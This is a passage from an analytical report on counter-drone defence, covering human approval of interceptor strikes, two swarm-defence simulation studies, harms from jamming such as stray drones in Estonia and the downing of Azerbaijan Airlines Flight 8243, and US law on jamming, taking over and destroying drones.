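Interceptor drones matter much more. Harasym and his colleagues report that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% between February and March 2026 and that by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. Usually, a radar operator directs the pilot to the target, and the pilot flies the interceptor using its camera. On some models, the pilot then marks the target on the screen and software steers the interceptor over the last few hundred metres. This helps when the target moves too fast for the pilot to react or when jamming cuts the video link.

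In that design, the pilot approves the attack by marking the target drone. Under the Pentagon's directive, such an interceptor would probably count as semi-autonomous. The pilot may not be able to cancel the attack once the link is lost. For a small interceptor a few seconds from impact, this is a modest loss of control, provided the software doesn't switch to another drone nearby.

When each interceptor has its own pilot, approvals don't queue, because ten pilots can make ten decisions at once, each with a close view of one drone. A queue forms when software flies the interceptors and one person supervises ten of them. Automating the flight therefore creates much of the pressure to automate the approval, because it leaves one person to make the decisions that ten pilots would have made.

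Supervision doesn't have to bring back the whole delay. The time budget puts approval before launch, but the interceptors could launch as soon as the software had classified the drones, and an operator could approve each interception on arrival. Anvil works in roughly this way. After 20 seconds of classification and 30 of flight, 50 seconds would remain for the operator to check the interceptors' camera pictures, long enough for ten approvals, with the jammer working in the meantime. This would require one interceptor in the air for every drone, including the drones that jamming would have stopped. A force with few interceptors couldn't do that unless it could land the unused ones and fly them again.

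### Two simulations of swarm defence

Simulations can vary one part of a defence at a time, which Ukraine's Air Force can't do during a raid. Two recent simulation studies tested how software should assign weapons against a swarm, but neither included an operator.

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulated 50 explosive drones attacking three zones of different value, defended by four fixed weapons. Each weapon needed time to turn towards a target and half a second to recharge after firing. The sensor data contained small position errors and sometimes gave the wrong size or explosive power for a drone.

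Palmas compared two ways of choosing targets. The first was a hand-written rule that weighed each drone's explosive power, its distance from the zones and the zones' value. The second used reinforcement learning, in which software tries many choices and gradually favours those that lead to better results. The software was trained for 80 million steps and lost points whenever a drone hit a zone, losing more for bigger explosions and more valuable zones.

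Across 500 simulated attacks, the learned method reduced average damage from 52.1% to 40.7% of what the swarm would have caused unopposed. It kept the weapons locked on to targets 67% of the time, up from 53%. Better target selection can therefore partly substitute for additional weapons. But the swarm still caused about 41% of the possible damage, even though the four weapons never had to wait for permission.

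Palmas proposes the software as an adviser, with a person "either approving recommendations or modifying them in real-time". The simulated battle is much too fast for a person to approve each recommendation. The software can choose a new target for each of the four weapons ten times a second, or up to 40 choices a second. The drones start roughly 125 to 160 metres from the centres of the zones, and the fastest could cover that in about five seconds, which is how long the operator in the example needs for one decision. A person could instead approve the attack on the swarm as a whole, or set the value of each zone beforehand.

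A larger battlefield would be slower, so this doesn't rule out human approval in practice, but the 41% figure doesn't measure how well the adviser would work with a person involved. Every object in the simulation is also hostile, so an operator who refused a recommendation could only make things worse, and the study could not have found any benefit from human approval.

In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, Pandey and Muniraj (2026) simulated six interceptor drones defending a cylinder of airspace against ten attackers. The interceptors were at least three times as fast as the attackers. A central computer ranked the attackers by how soon they would arrive and how dangerous they seemed, assigned interceptors to them, and changed the assignments as new detections came in.

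With perfect sensing, the interceptors caught 99.9% of the attackers over 5,000 runs. With sensors that sometimes missed attackers or misjudged their positions, they caught 85.6%. If each of ten attackers independently has an 85.6% chance of being caught, the chance of catching all ten is about 21%. In a separate set of 100 runs with slightly different settings, the full method kept out every attacker 23% of the time.

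Pandey and Muniraj also tested the method with parts removed or replaced. When they replaced the computer's joint assignment of interceptors to attackers with a simpler rule that made one match at a time, the share of perfect defences fell from 23% to 7%. Removing the software that predicted each attacker's risk made no difference in the same test.

Pandey and Muniraj tested the full method with a stricter detection threshold, which they describe as degraded sensing. It kept out every attacker in 27% of runs, slightly more than the 23% under ordinary conditions, though the difference could easily be chance. A stricter threshold might prevent interceptors from being sent after poor detections. The comparison between perfect and imperfect sensing is still informative, but it doesn't show that a commander could improve the defence just by lowering the detection threshold.

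The computer in this simulation goes from detection to pursuit without human approval and can reassign an interceptor after launch, so any approval step would have to allow for reassignment. If an operator approves interceptor A against drone 3 and the computer then sends it after drone 5, the approval no longer matches the interceptor's target. Approving all ten attackers as a group would solve this, because the computer could then reassign interceptors among them, though an eleventh drone would need a new approval.

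### What runs out first

One view is that commanders must stop requiring approval for each shot. The time budget supports this for jet-powered drones, because it leaves no time for a person to approve a shot. A commander who expects them at short range must either authorize shots in advance or not fire. Waiting for certainty also let a drone through at al-Tanf in 2023.

This argument is weaker for the propeller drones that made up most of the big raids in spring 2026. Ukraine stopped 906 of 948 drones on one day with a defence that still included many human gunners and pilots. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that volume alone makes human decisions impossible. It doesn't prove that a person approved every shot, and some missile systems can fire automatically.

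Others would keep the approval step by adding people and grouping targets. Ukraine's many crews are the best evidence for this approach. The main drawback is the labour required. In the original example, 100 drones arriving together would require 25 operators, who might then have nothing to do for a week. Approving drones in groups of five would reduce this to ten operators, each with two seconds per drone. At some point the operators would be confirming that an attack was under way instead of checking each target. This is still worth doing, but one person could do it almost as well as ten.

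The third view is that shortages of interceptors and sensors limit the defense before the approval step does. To see how these limits interact, suppose 12 drones arrive at a base with six interceptors, each of which hits 80% of the time.

| Defence | Interceptors launched | Drones stopped on average |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, who can approve four | 4 | 3.2 |
| Two operators, who can approve eight | 6 | 4.8 |
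| No approval step | 6 | 4.8 |
| One operator, 12 interceptors | 4 | 3.2 |
| No approval step, 12 interceptors | 12 | 9.6 |

With six interceptors, adding a second operator helps as much as removing the approval step. Removing the step helps more only when the base has more than eight interceptors to launch. Buying more interceptors does not help while a single operator is the limit. A commander therefore has to know whether operators or interceptors are the limit at a particular base, and this may change during the night as the launchers empty.

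The evidence from Ukraine mostly favours this third view. Jet-powered drones got through far more often than slower ones, and the published explanations are that interceptors can't catch them. Attackers also got through in both simulations, although neither included an approval step. One war can also cause shortages in another. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from an average of 37% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in April, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung suggests that heavy American use of interceptor missiles in the Iran conflict may have contributed. Those missiles are too scarce to use on cheap drones, and an automatic launcher would use them up faster.

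However, that evidence is biased. Air forces readily admit that they lack interceptors because doing so helps them get more, but they have less reason to publish how many drones got through while a crew waited for approval. For example, the public record of the March 2026 attack in Kuwait does not show whether detection, approval or weapons failed.

A military could check whether waiting for approval lets drones through to its own bases by recording, for each drone that got through, when the radar first tracked it, when someone asked for permission to fire, when the answer came and when the weapon fired. If interceptors were often loaded and ready before the answer came, the base would need more operators, approvals that cover larger groups of drones, or permission in advance. If the answer usually came before an interceptor was free, removing the human approver would add mistakes without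 stopping any more drones.

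## Harm from electronic defence: stray drones in the Baltic region and Flight 8243

In a mass raid, jamming the drones first can leave fewer for people to decide about, which is a good reason to let jammers start automatically. But a jammed drone still comes down somewhere, and jamming satellite navigation also blocks it for uninvolved aircraft.

Both problems have occurred during the war in Ukraine. In 2026, stray Ukrainian attack drones came down in Estonia, and Russian jamming is one suspected cause. On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 lost satellite navigation on its way to Grozny, Russia. Russian air-defence missiles then damaged the plane, and it crashed, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

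### Where the stray drones came down

Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days in 2026, according to figures from Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Herem said that six had fallen on Estonian territory. His published list clearly identifies five:

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
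|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Auvere power plant | Drone struck the chimney |
| 31 March | Lake Peipus | Drone fell |
| 31 March | Near Hammaste | Drone fell |
| 19 May | Near Umbursi and Kamari | Romanian air-defence aircraft destroyed the drone |
| Unknown | Near Aakre | Wreckage found on 24 August |

Ukraine was using such drones to attack targets in Russia, so most of them presumably carried explosives. Daily Baltic doesn't report whether any exploded on the ground. The drone at Auvere could easily have hit a more important part of the power plant, although nobody is known to have aimed it there.

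Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on the night before 11 November. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia briefly told people to seek shelter. Ukrainian drones had also strayed into Finland earlier in the year. NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

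### Diverted or sent?

The Estonian evidence makes it more likely that the drones were pushed off course or strayed through error than that someone planned their route across the border. Ukraine denies planning routes through Estonia, and Herem said that the surviving parts of the drones did not contradict this. He also said that thousands of drones had attacked Russian targets near Estonia in the same period. If the number was 4,000, about 1% strayed into Estonia, and most of those left within minutes. A country using Estonia as a shortcut would probably have sent more drones through it.

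This doesn't establish that jamming was the cause. Herem lists mistakes in programming the route, technical faults, and electronic interference or physical damage from Russian air defences among the possible causes. In June, 24 Канал wrote only that Russian electronic warfare may have sent the drones there. Tricarico (2026), in *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten*, went further and presented the drone flights as part of Russia's electronic warfare.

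Investigators could tell these causes apart if they recovered a drone's flight log. A drone that loses satellite signals and continues on inertial sensors drifts gradually. A three-degree heading error would put it about five kilometres off course after 100 kilometres, enough to cross a border it was meant to fly beside. A spoofed drone's log could show it on course while radar showed it somewhere else. If someone had entered the wrong route, the log and the radar track would agree.

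Without a log, a drone's track can fit several explanations. On 1 September, Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border, and one flew towards the city of Narva. Estonia activated ground-based air defences and Turkish fighters took off, but the drone turned back before it reached the border (Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). Jamming may have caused the approach, the turn, both or neither. Herem also has no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia before entering Estonia on 11 November.

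A defender could also use spoofing to push drones over a border on purpose. Herem's account contains no evidence that Russia did this.

Ukrainian jamming could cause the same trouble for Ukraine's neighbours. Later on 1 September, hours after a large Russian raid on Ukraine, a resident of eastern Romania found a damaged drone. Jamming might have sent it there, but so might a fault, gunfire or its planned route.

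### One country's jammer, another country's shot

An automatic soft kill in one country can force a hard-kill decision in another. If a Russian jammer pushes an armed drone away from a port and into Estonia, the jamming has worked by the usual measure, because the port is safe. But Estonia then has to decide whether to shoot the drone down, as the Romanian crew did on 19 May.

Estonia is not well equipped to make that decision every night. Its radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, according to Herem. It has weapons that can destroy drones, but keeping them ready around the clock in peacetime would take more than 1,000 people all year, a burden that does not fall on the commander who switches on the jammer.

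### The flight to Grozny

The Embraer 190 left Baku just before 7 a.m. Grozny time, on a morning when Ukrainian drones were reportedly attacking the Grozny area. Kazakhstan led the investigation because the aircraft crashed there. Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport (2025) published the preliminary report, which includes radio transcripts. Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau* adds data that the aircraft broadcast in flight. The times below are in UTC, three hours behind Grozny.

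| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:26 | Crew reports losing both GPS receivers |
| 04:37 | Terrain alarm sounds, and the flight recorder's clock jumps by 4 minutes 32 seconds |
| 04:53 | Crew abandons the first approach to Grozny |
| 05:02 | Tower says it cannot see the aircraft |
| 05:07 | Tower gives the aircraft's bearing and distance again |
| 05:11 | Crew abandons the second approach and decides to return to Baku |
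| 05:13:31 | Cockpit recorder picks up a bang, and the controls fail within seconds |
| 05:13:56 | Cockpit recorder picks up another bang |
| 05:42 | Crew decides to head for Aktau |
| 06:28 | Aircraft hits the ground about 5 km from the runway |

The evidence of satellite interference is strong. Flightradar24 stopped receiving positions from the aircraft at 04:25, then received positions that were probably false between 04:37 and 04:40. The terrain alarm sounded in the same period, when the aircraft was at about 13,000 feet. The US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by the business aviation association NBAA (2023), lists false "pull up" warnings, incorrect times and sudden jumps in position among the effects of GPS interference. A receiver that only loses its signal is unlikely to jump to a wrong time or place, so the aircraft probably encountered spoofing as well as jamming.

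The crew could still fly the aircraft. They asked for an approach using a ground radio beacon, with headings from the controller. After they explained that they needed an approach without satellite navigation, the controller told them to expect a satellite-based one, and they had to correct him. They abandoned the first approach because it was not stable. Someone in the cockpit also mentioned losing the autopilot's lateral navigation. Low cloud and mist made flying the approach harder.

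At 05:09 the tower put the aircraft's height at 330 metres, while the crew read 500. The discrepancy probably came from different altimeter settings, not jamming. Pilots can set an altimeter to show height above sea level or above the runway. At Grozny that morning, those two settings differed by 20 hectopascals, or roughly 165 metres, which is close to the 170-metre gap.

Just before the first bang, both engines and all three hydraulic systems were working normally. Within 25 seconds, the hydraulic systems had lost nearly all their pressure. The elevators, ailerons and rudder stayed fixed in neutral for the rest of the flight. The crew thought they had hit birds and later suspected an exploding oxygen cylinder. They flew for 74 minutes by varying the engines' thrust, crossed the Caspian Sea and came within five kilometres of a runway. Twenty-nine people survived the crash.

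### Russia's admission and the remaining disputes

The Kremlin first blamed a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). Three days after the crash, President Putin apologised for an incident in Russian airspace but did not accept responsibility. The next day, Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said the aircraft had come under fire from the ground near Grozny (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Aliyev says that downed Azerbaijan Airlines flight was ‘shot at from ground’*, 2024).

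In October 2025, Putin acknowledged Russia's part in the crash. He said that two Russian missiles had exploded beside the aircraft, according to AeroInside's *Azerbaijan E190 near Aktau on Dec 25th 2024*. *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* (Петрова, 2026) reports that Russia and Azerbaijan announced a compensation agreement in April 2026. Their joint statement described an unintentional air-defence strike.

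The physical evidence fits the admission. Investigators found many holes in the tail, left wing and left engine, and pieces of foreign metal in the wreckage. The Kazakh ministry's interim statement of December 2025 reports no sign that the oxygen cylinders exploded and concludes that the damage was "presumably caused by the impact of warhead elements", as translated in OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. The investigators could not establish which weapon the fragments came from. Azerbaijani accounts name the Pantsir-S, a Russian short-range air-defence system. Identifying the weapon would help show what the missile crew could see.

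Putin and Azerbaijani officials also disagree about whether the damaged aircraft could have landed in Russia. Putin said that the crew had the option of landing at Makhachkala, a Russian city on the Caspian, but chose to fly on (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau*, 2025). Azerbaijani officials have said that Russia refused to let the aircraft land. The timeline partly supports Putin, since the crew asked for headings to Makhachkala, discussed the weather there and then chose Baku. However, they did not know when they chose Baku that missiles had damaged their aircraft.

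Some accounts also overstate the jamming. *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, relays a claim that electronic warfare "fully disrupted" the aircraft's communications. The pilots talked to controllers before and after the missiles exploded, so the voice radio cannot have been fully disrupted. Kazakhstan was still preparing its final report in April 2026.

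### Did jamming make the aircraft look like a drone?

An air-defence crew can recognise an airliner in several ways. The aircraft broadcasts its identity and a position that it normally computes from GPS, and its transponder can answer a radar query without GPS. It also follows an expected route. Civil controllers know about the flight and can warn the military.

Jamming satellite navigation can stop an airliner from broadcasting its position, and spoofing can make it broadcast a false one. Either can also take the airliner off its expected route by making its pilots navigate less accurately. Soldiers who judge aircraft by position and route, as in the "duck test", might then mistake the airliner for an intruder.

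Jamming can defeat several safeguards at once, which people who design layered defences may overlook if they treat each safeguard as independent. Suppose a crew holds fire if any one of three checks reveals an airliner: its broadcast position, its route or a call from civil controllers. If each check independently fails 10% of the time (an invented figure), all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. If jamming defeats the first two, the crew depends on the call alone, and the failure rate rises to one in ten. A jammer could therefore make a missile far more dangerous to airliners even if the rules for firing stay the same.

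An approval step would not necessarily correct this. The person approving the shot would be looking at data the jammer had already damaged, and might not know the jammer was on. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had a similar problem.

The records confirm only part of this chain for Flight 8243. The aircraft lost its satellite position, and its broadcast position disappeared or became false. But no public evidence shows what the missile crew saw or whether they used broadcast positions. They probably had their own radar. The aircraft was far larger than a propeller-driven Shahed and was climbing at 225 knots (about 260 miles per hour), much faster than a Shahed can fly. The tower could also see it again at 05:07, six minutes before the first bang. Bad position data alone is therefore a weak explanation for mistaking the aircraft for a drone.

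RNT Foundation's *Dozens dead, GPS interference a factor* (2024) expresses much more confidence, although it was written the day after the crash, before investigators had read the flight recorders. The foundation, which campaigns for more reliable navigation systems, wrote that it couldn't see how interference could not have been a factor.

Poor coordination could explain the shot even if there was no jamming. Russia's aviation agency said it had closed the airspace around Grozny because of the drones, but did not say when (Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ-190AR 4K-AZ65, Wednesday 25 December 2024*). Azerbaijan's transport ministry says that Grozny's controllers learned of a security regime called "Clover" at 05:21:42 (JAMnews' *Crashed AZAL plane was fully operational prior to Grozny*). Clover was apparently the closure, and the notice came eight minutes after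 the aircraft's controls failed. If the missile crew thought the airspace was already closed, they would have expected to see only drones.

In July 2025, an Azerbaijani outlet published a note in which a Russian captain, Dmitry Paladichuk, apparently took responsibility for passing on the final order to fire. The note reportedly also mentions fog and communication problems. If it is authentic, people in the chain of command approved the shot, and their approval did not protect the aircraft. Kazakh investigators are still examining how civil and military authorities coordinated.

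There is better evidence that jamming kept the aircraft in danger for longer. If the first approach had succeeded, the passengers would have been on the ground about 20 minutes before the missiles exploded. Losing GPS made that approach harder, though the cloud might have prevented a landing anyway.

The crew reported losing GPS 47 minutes before the first bang, so time pressure cannot excuse the lack of coordination. Civil controllers had enough time to tell the air-defence forces that an airliner without GPS was approaching Grozny, and to send the airliner home. It is still not known whether anyone warned those forces.

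### The case for jamming despite the harm

The usual reply is that a jammed drone often falls short of its target. Many of Ukraine's "lost" drones come down in fields or water. Jamming that diverts a drone from a block of flats to a field does a great deal of good, even if the drone explodes. Choosing to do nothing lets the attacker decide where the explosion happens.

Hard kill also drops debris, and it can do worse harm in the air. The crew of Flight 8243 still had a working aircraft after losing GPS, and they had already decided to return to Baku when missile fragments destroyed the controls. Without the missiles they would probably have got there, so it would be wrong to attribute the 38 deaths to jamming alone.

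These are good arguments for using jammers but weaker ones for letting a machine decide when to use them, because jamming can harm people the defender never considered. A drone that loses power at a height of 1,000 metres while flying at 50 metres per second lands within about 700 metres, ignoring air resistance, so a gunner can check a map and wait until that ground is clear. A jammed drone with an hour of fuel left could fly another 180 kilometres at that speed, possibly into another country.

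Jamming satellite navigation can also affect an airliner much farther away than the drone it is meant to stop. A transmitter on flat ground has a line of sight of up to about 36 kilometres to a drone flying at 100 metres, and up to about 340 kilometres to an aircraft at 30,000 feet, the cruising height of Flight 8243. The signal weakens with distance, so not every jammer can disrupt a receiver that far away, but a powerful one may affect aircraft that its operator has no reason to watch.

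| Event | Who bears the harm | Did anyone choose the place? |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed drone falls short | Whoever is below | Usually not |
| Jammed drone crosses a border | People in a country outside the fight | Usually not, though a spoofer might |
| Satellite jamming disrupts an airliner | Passengers and crew | No |
| Gun or missile brings down a drone | People below the engagement | Partly, through when and where the crew fires |
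| Missile hits an airliner by mistake | Passengers, crew and people below | The crew chose the target but misjudged what it was |

A takeover is different from all of these when it works, because the defender picks the landing point.

### Which jamming could start by itself

A narrow control-link jammer aimed at one nearby drone is still a reasonable candidate for automatic use, provided that someone has considered where the drone will go after it loses contact with its pilot. If it is programmed to fly home and home is across a border, a person should decide whether to jam it.

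Jamming satellite navigation needs stricter limits because it affects every receiver in range. A commander could approve it for a particular night after consulting civil controllers, and software could then switch it on when drones arrived. The software could also block jamming while an airliner was approaching a nearby airport, and warn every missile crew in the area that the positions aircraft broadcast had become unreliable. Until the jamming stopped, those crews would need evidence that didn't depend on GPS, such as a transponder query and a direct answer from the civil controllers, before they fired at anything that could be an airliner.

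Clearing the airspace before each use of the satellite jammer could ground flights for hours, and a false alarm near a busy airport might strand thousands of passengers. A commander might therefore prefer to leave the jammer off and rely more on the guns.

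## United States law on jamming, taking over and shooting down drones

A commander at war chooses between jamming a drone and shooting it down mainly by judging which will stop it and which will hurt fewer people. Inside the United States, either can be a crime, as can taking over a drone or even intercepting its control signal to find out who is flying it. Congress has exempted federal agencies, soldiers and some police officers, and it put jamming, takeover and destruction on the same list of permitted actions.

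### What a security guard may not do

Suppose a guard at a private power station sees a quadcopter hovering over a transformer. He can watch it with a camera, a microphone or a suitably licensed radar. Almost anything else he might do could break a federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) identifies most of the laws in this table:

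| What the guard does | Federal law he may break |
|---|---|
| Intercepts the control signal | Wiretap Act; Pen/Trap Statute, on collecting data about communications |
| Jams the control link | Section 333 of the Communications Act, on radio interference |
| Jams or spoofs satellite navigation | Section 333; a ban on interfering with satellites |
| Takes over the drone | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; possibly the aircraft piracy law |
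| Shoots the drone down | Aircraft sabotage law |

The last row applies because a drone is legally an aircraft. Federal aviation law defines an aircraft as any contrivance invented, used or designed to fly in the air, whatever its size and with or without a pilot on board. Wilfully damaging or destroying an aircraft is a felony, as Mumm explains in the textbook chapter *Developing a C-UAS Strategy*, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Congress evidently thinks this sabotage law can apply to drones, since it is one of the statutes from which Congress exempts the agencies that may shoot them down. A lawyer might still argue that the law, which was passed in 1956 with airliners in mind, doesn't cover every hobbyist's quadcopter.

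Soft kill does not appear to be a lesser offence than hard kill under US law. If the guard's jammer makes the quadcopter crash, he may have damaged an aircraft as well as interfered with a radio. Mumm adds that someone who hacks a drone to make it safe could be charged with grand larceny for taking property worth several hundred dollars.

### Six actions on one list

The main exemption for civilian agencies is section 124n of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. Congress passed it in 2018 for the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. It lets them detect and track a drone, warn its operator, disrupt its control, take control of it, confiscate it, and use reasonable force to disable, damage or destroy it.

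Congress extended this authority eight times between September 2023 and March 2025, once by only five weeks. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, renewed it until September 2031 and made two larger changes. Federal agents could previously act only to protect designated sites and events, but they may now also act where necessary to "enforce the law" or "protect the public". The act also gave state and local police and prison agencies their own authority, which they had lacked.

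The military's exemption, section 130i of title 10, has the same name, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, and lists the same six actions. It covers sites in the United States that the Secretary of Defense has designated and that serve listed missions, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defence. Other closed bases can qualify if the secretary certifies them as critical to national defence. A third law, *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, gives the Department of Energy similar powers at nuclear sites.

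| Who | Detect by intercepting signals | Jam or take over | Destroy | Where | Coordination | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security and Justice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Designated sites and events, or where needed to enforce the law or protect the public | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), if aviation might suffer | September 2031 |
| Military | Yes | Yes | Yes | Designated military sites | Transportation Department and FAA, on guidance that might affect aviation | December 2030 |
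| Energy Department | Yes | Yes | Yes | Certain nuclear sites | Transportation Department | – |
| Police and prison officers with full certification | Yes | Yes, with listed equipment | Permitted by statute, but the known equipment categories are electronic | Where a drone threatens people, facilities, large events, infrastructure or prisons | FBI, Homeland Security, FAA and, for transmitters, the radio regulator | December 2031 |
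| Police and prison officers with detection certification only | Yes | No | No | As above | Depends on whether the equipment transmits | December 2031 |
| Private guards and site owners | No | No | No | – | – | – |

Private guards' options have therefore not changed, except that they may now be able to call a local officer who can act. Few officers can, as the FBI had trained only 61, from 46 agencies, by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The country has about 18,000 police agencies. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that the FBI expects to train about 150 people a year and thinks most agencies will limit themselves to detection. A full programme can cost around $500,000, whereas the detection course is online and takes about 90 minutes.

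### Do the statutes rank soft kill below hard kill?

United States statutes barely distinguish between jamming a drone, taking it over and shooting it down. For police, Congress mainly distinguished watching a drone from acting on it in flight. Section 124n lists jamming a drone, taking it over and using force against it together, and an officer needs the FBI's full certification to do any of them.

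Section 124n allows reasonable force "if necessary", which could make force a last resort. Section 130i omits those words, but the difference probably matters little because both laws require every action, including jamming, to be necessary.

Other provisions treat soft kill and hard kill alike or restrict soft kill more. Military guidance must require due consideration, when practicable, of identifying or warning the operator first, whether troops plan to jam, take over, seize or destroy the drone. When Homeland Security and Justice assess the risks at a site, they must consider minimising the use of technology that disrupts radio or electronic signals. Congress did not single out guns or nets in this way. Concern about jamming is reasonable because a jammer can affect an airport several miles away, but this provision is nearly the opposite of the usual assumption that electronic defeat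 needs less control.

The detailed rule for police, which Homeland Security and Justice issued on 1 July 2026, comes closer to a ranking. It begins in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (2026) and requires officers to use the "least disruptive effective means" available. Before any action that may disable, damage or destroy a drone, they must weigh the threat against the danger to other people, including from falling debris, harm to aircraft and disrupted communications. They must not take the action if it would create a greater risk than the drone does.

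This ranks responses by their likely harm in the particular case. A takeover would usually come before a jammer, and either would usually come before a gun. But a wide-area jammer can do more harm than a net, so an officer can't choose a response just by whether it counts as soft or hard kill.

Under this authority, police may use only the categories of technology on the approved equipment list. ASIS International describes 21 approved systems from seven vendors, and the categories it names cover signal interception, takeover and jamming. An officer who decided that a net was the safest choice might therefore have no lawful way to fire one.

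### A certified officer has to start the jammer

American police may not let a jammer start automatically, though many armies do and require approval only before firing a gun. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the person who switches on a jammer or takes over a drone must hold the FBI's certification and a drone pilot's licence. Supervision by a certified officer is not enough, because the certified officer must be the one who "directly executes the mitigation command or function".

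Certified personnel near the scene must also decide in real time that the drone is a credible threat, based on a current sign that this particular aircraft poses a risk. Earlier flights at the same place can support the decision but cannot justify it alone. The automatic takeover tier suggested earlier, in which software lands unapproved drones inside a closed zone, would almost certainly break this rule. The commander could choose the landing points and close off the ground beforehand, but an officer would still have to judge each drone and give the command.

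Under the rule, a senior official must sign an operations plan before police deploy a jammer. The plan can cover up to 30 days, or a year at a fixed site such as a prison. The agency normally has to notify federal authorities 30 days ahead. These steps set the place, equipment and team, but do not approve jamming any particular drone.

When a drone heads for a stadium, the officer must make reasonable efforts to check that it is not a known authorized aircraft, decide whether it is a credible threat, warn the pilot if there is time, and choose a response. World Cup officials expected to have about 90 seconds for a similar sequence. The officer must notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on the jammer, or as soon as practicable, and send a report within 48 hours.

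A senior officer, such as a police chief, may order the operator to hold back, but may not order jamming if the operator has concluded that the drone is not a credible threat or that the response would be disproportionate. The agency may not punish the operator for refusing in good faith. This is unusually strong protection for the person who approves the response, but it guards only against a superior's mistaken order. If the operator confidently mistakes a harmless drone for a threat, a supervisor has to notice in time to intervene.

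In an emergency, police may skip the advance coordination if a drone poses an imminent risk to human life. Those with only the detection certificate may not use this exception, so an officer alone with a working jammer would not be allowed to switch it on, even if a drone carrying a bomb were approaching.

The rule does not apply to federal agencies or the military. Neither section 124n nor section 130i settles whether a person must start each jamming transmission. Anduril's Pulsar might therefore be able to jam automatically at a military base, subject to the Pentagon's own policies, but a police officer outside the gate would have to start the same device by hand.

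### Wider powers for base commanders

On 26 January 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 publicised new guidance for base commanders that Defense Secretary Hegseth had signed on 8 December. This guidance, mentioned earlier, lets commanders extend their defences beyond the fence. Smith (2026) reports in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* that it replaced directives that had limited defensive action to a base's boundary.

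The Pentagon itself seems to have imposed the boundary limit. Under section 130i, the drone must threaten a designated site but does not have to be above it. The Secretary of Defense defines what counts as a threat, after consulting the Secretary of Transportation. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the task force, said the guidance made clear that unauthorized flights are "a surveillance threat even before they breach an installation perimeter".

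A quadcopter filming from across the road can therefore count as a threat, which affects both how far out the defences may act and which weapon they may use. The statute sets the same legal threshold for jamming the quadcopter and for shooting it down. However, the commander must give due consideration to injury and property damage, and those risks will usually weigh against firing over a public road. The Pentagon's autonomy directive also limits the use of an automatic gun, because it waives senior review for defence against certain kinds of attack, and a hovering camera drone does not qualify.

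The guidance also now lets the heads of the military services designate sites for protection and delegate that power to their service chiefs, and it allows trained contractors to help run the defences. Police contractors may repair a jammer but may not operate it against a drone. Congress allows people who suffer injury or lose property because of the military's action at bases to claim compensation under existing federal claims laws.

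### The extra permission for radio

A police department with trained officers, an approved jammer and a signed plan would still need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the civilian radio regulator, to jam a drone. It would not need that permission to use a net or a gun. Congress exempted police from the criminal laws on aircraft, computers and wiretapping, but it did not mention the Communications Act. That act requires federal authorization to transmit, and its section 333 bans wilful interference with authorized radio communications.

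The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) gave that permission to all qualifying agencies at once on 2 July 2026. It lets them use any system on the approved list, anywhere in the country, for 180 days. The permission expires at the end of December 2026 unless the commission replaces it, and officials can end it sooner without a hearing. Police authority to destroy a drone has no comparable deadline before 2031.

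The commission also concluded that the section 333 ban does not apply to the federal government and that police acting under the SAFER SKIES Act will not be liable. The FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*, a fact sheet released the same day, explains the legal theory, derivative immunity, which extends the government's protection to others who act for it.

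CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the commission to reconsider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that Congress could have exempted police from section 333 but did not, and that derivative immunity protects only the government's agents. It also wants a pilot programme and clear protection for other radio users, including a requirement that police notify, coordinate with or get approval from affected networks before deploying a jammer. The commission took comments until late September.

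CTIA has a good point about immunity. Local agencies do not look much like agents of the federal government, because the police rule describes them as acting under their own authority, and federal officials review their operations plans without approving or rejecting them. But the commission's result is probably close to what Congress intended. Section 124n expressly permits police to interfere with radio communications that control a drone, and that permission would be nearly worthless if the interference remained illegal.

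This argument covers only interference with the drone's own link. Congress did not expressly permit interference with a nearby shop's card reader or a hospital's wireless network. A narrow jammer that copies one drone's protocol is therefore easier to defend legally than one that jams a whole band.

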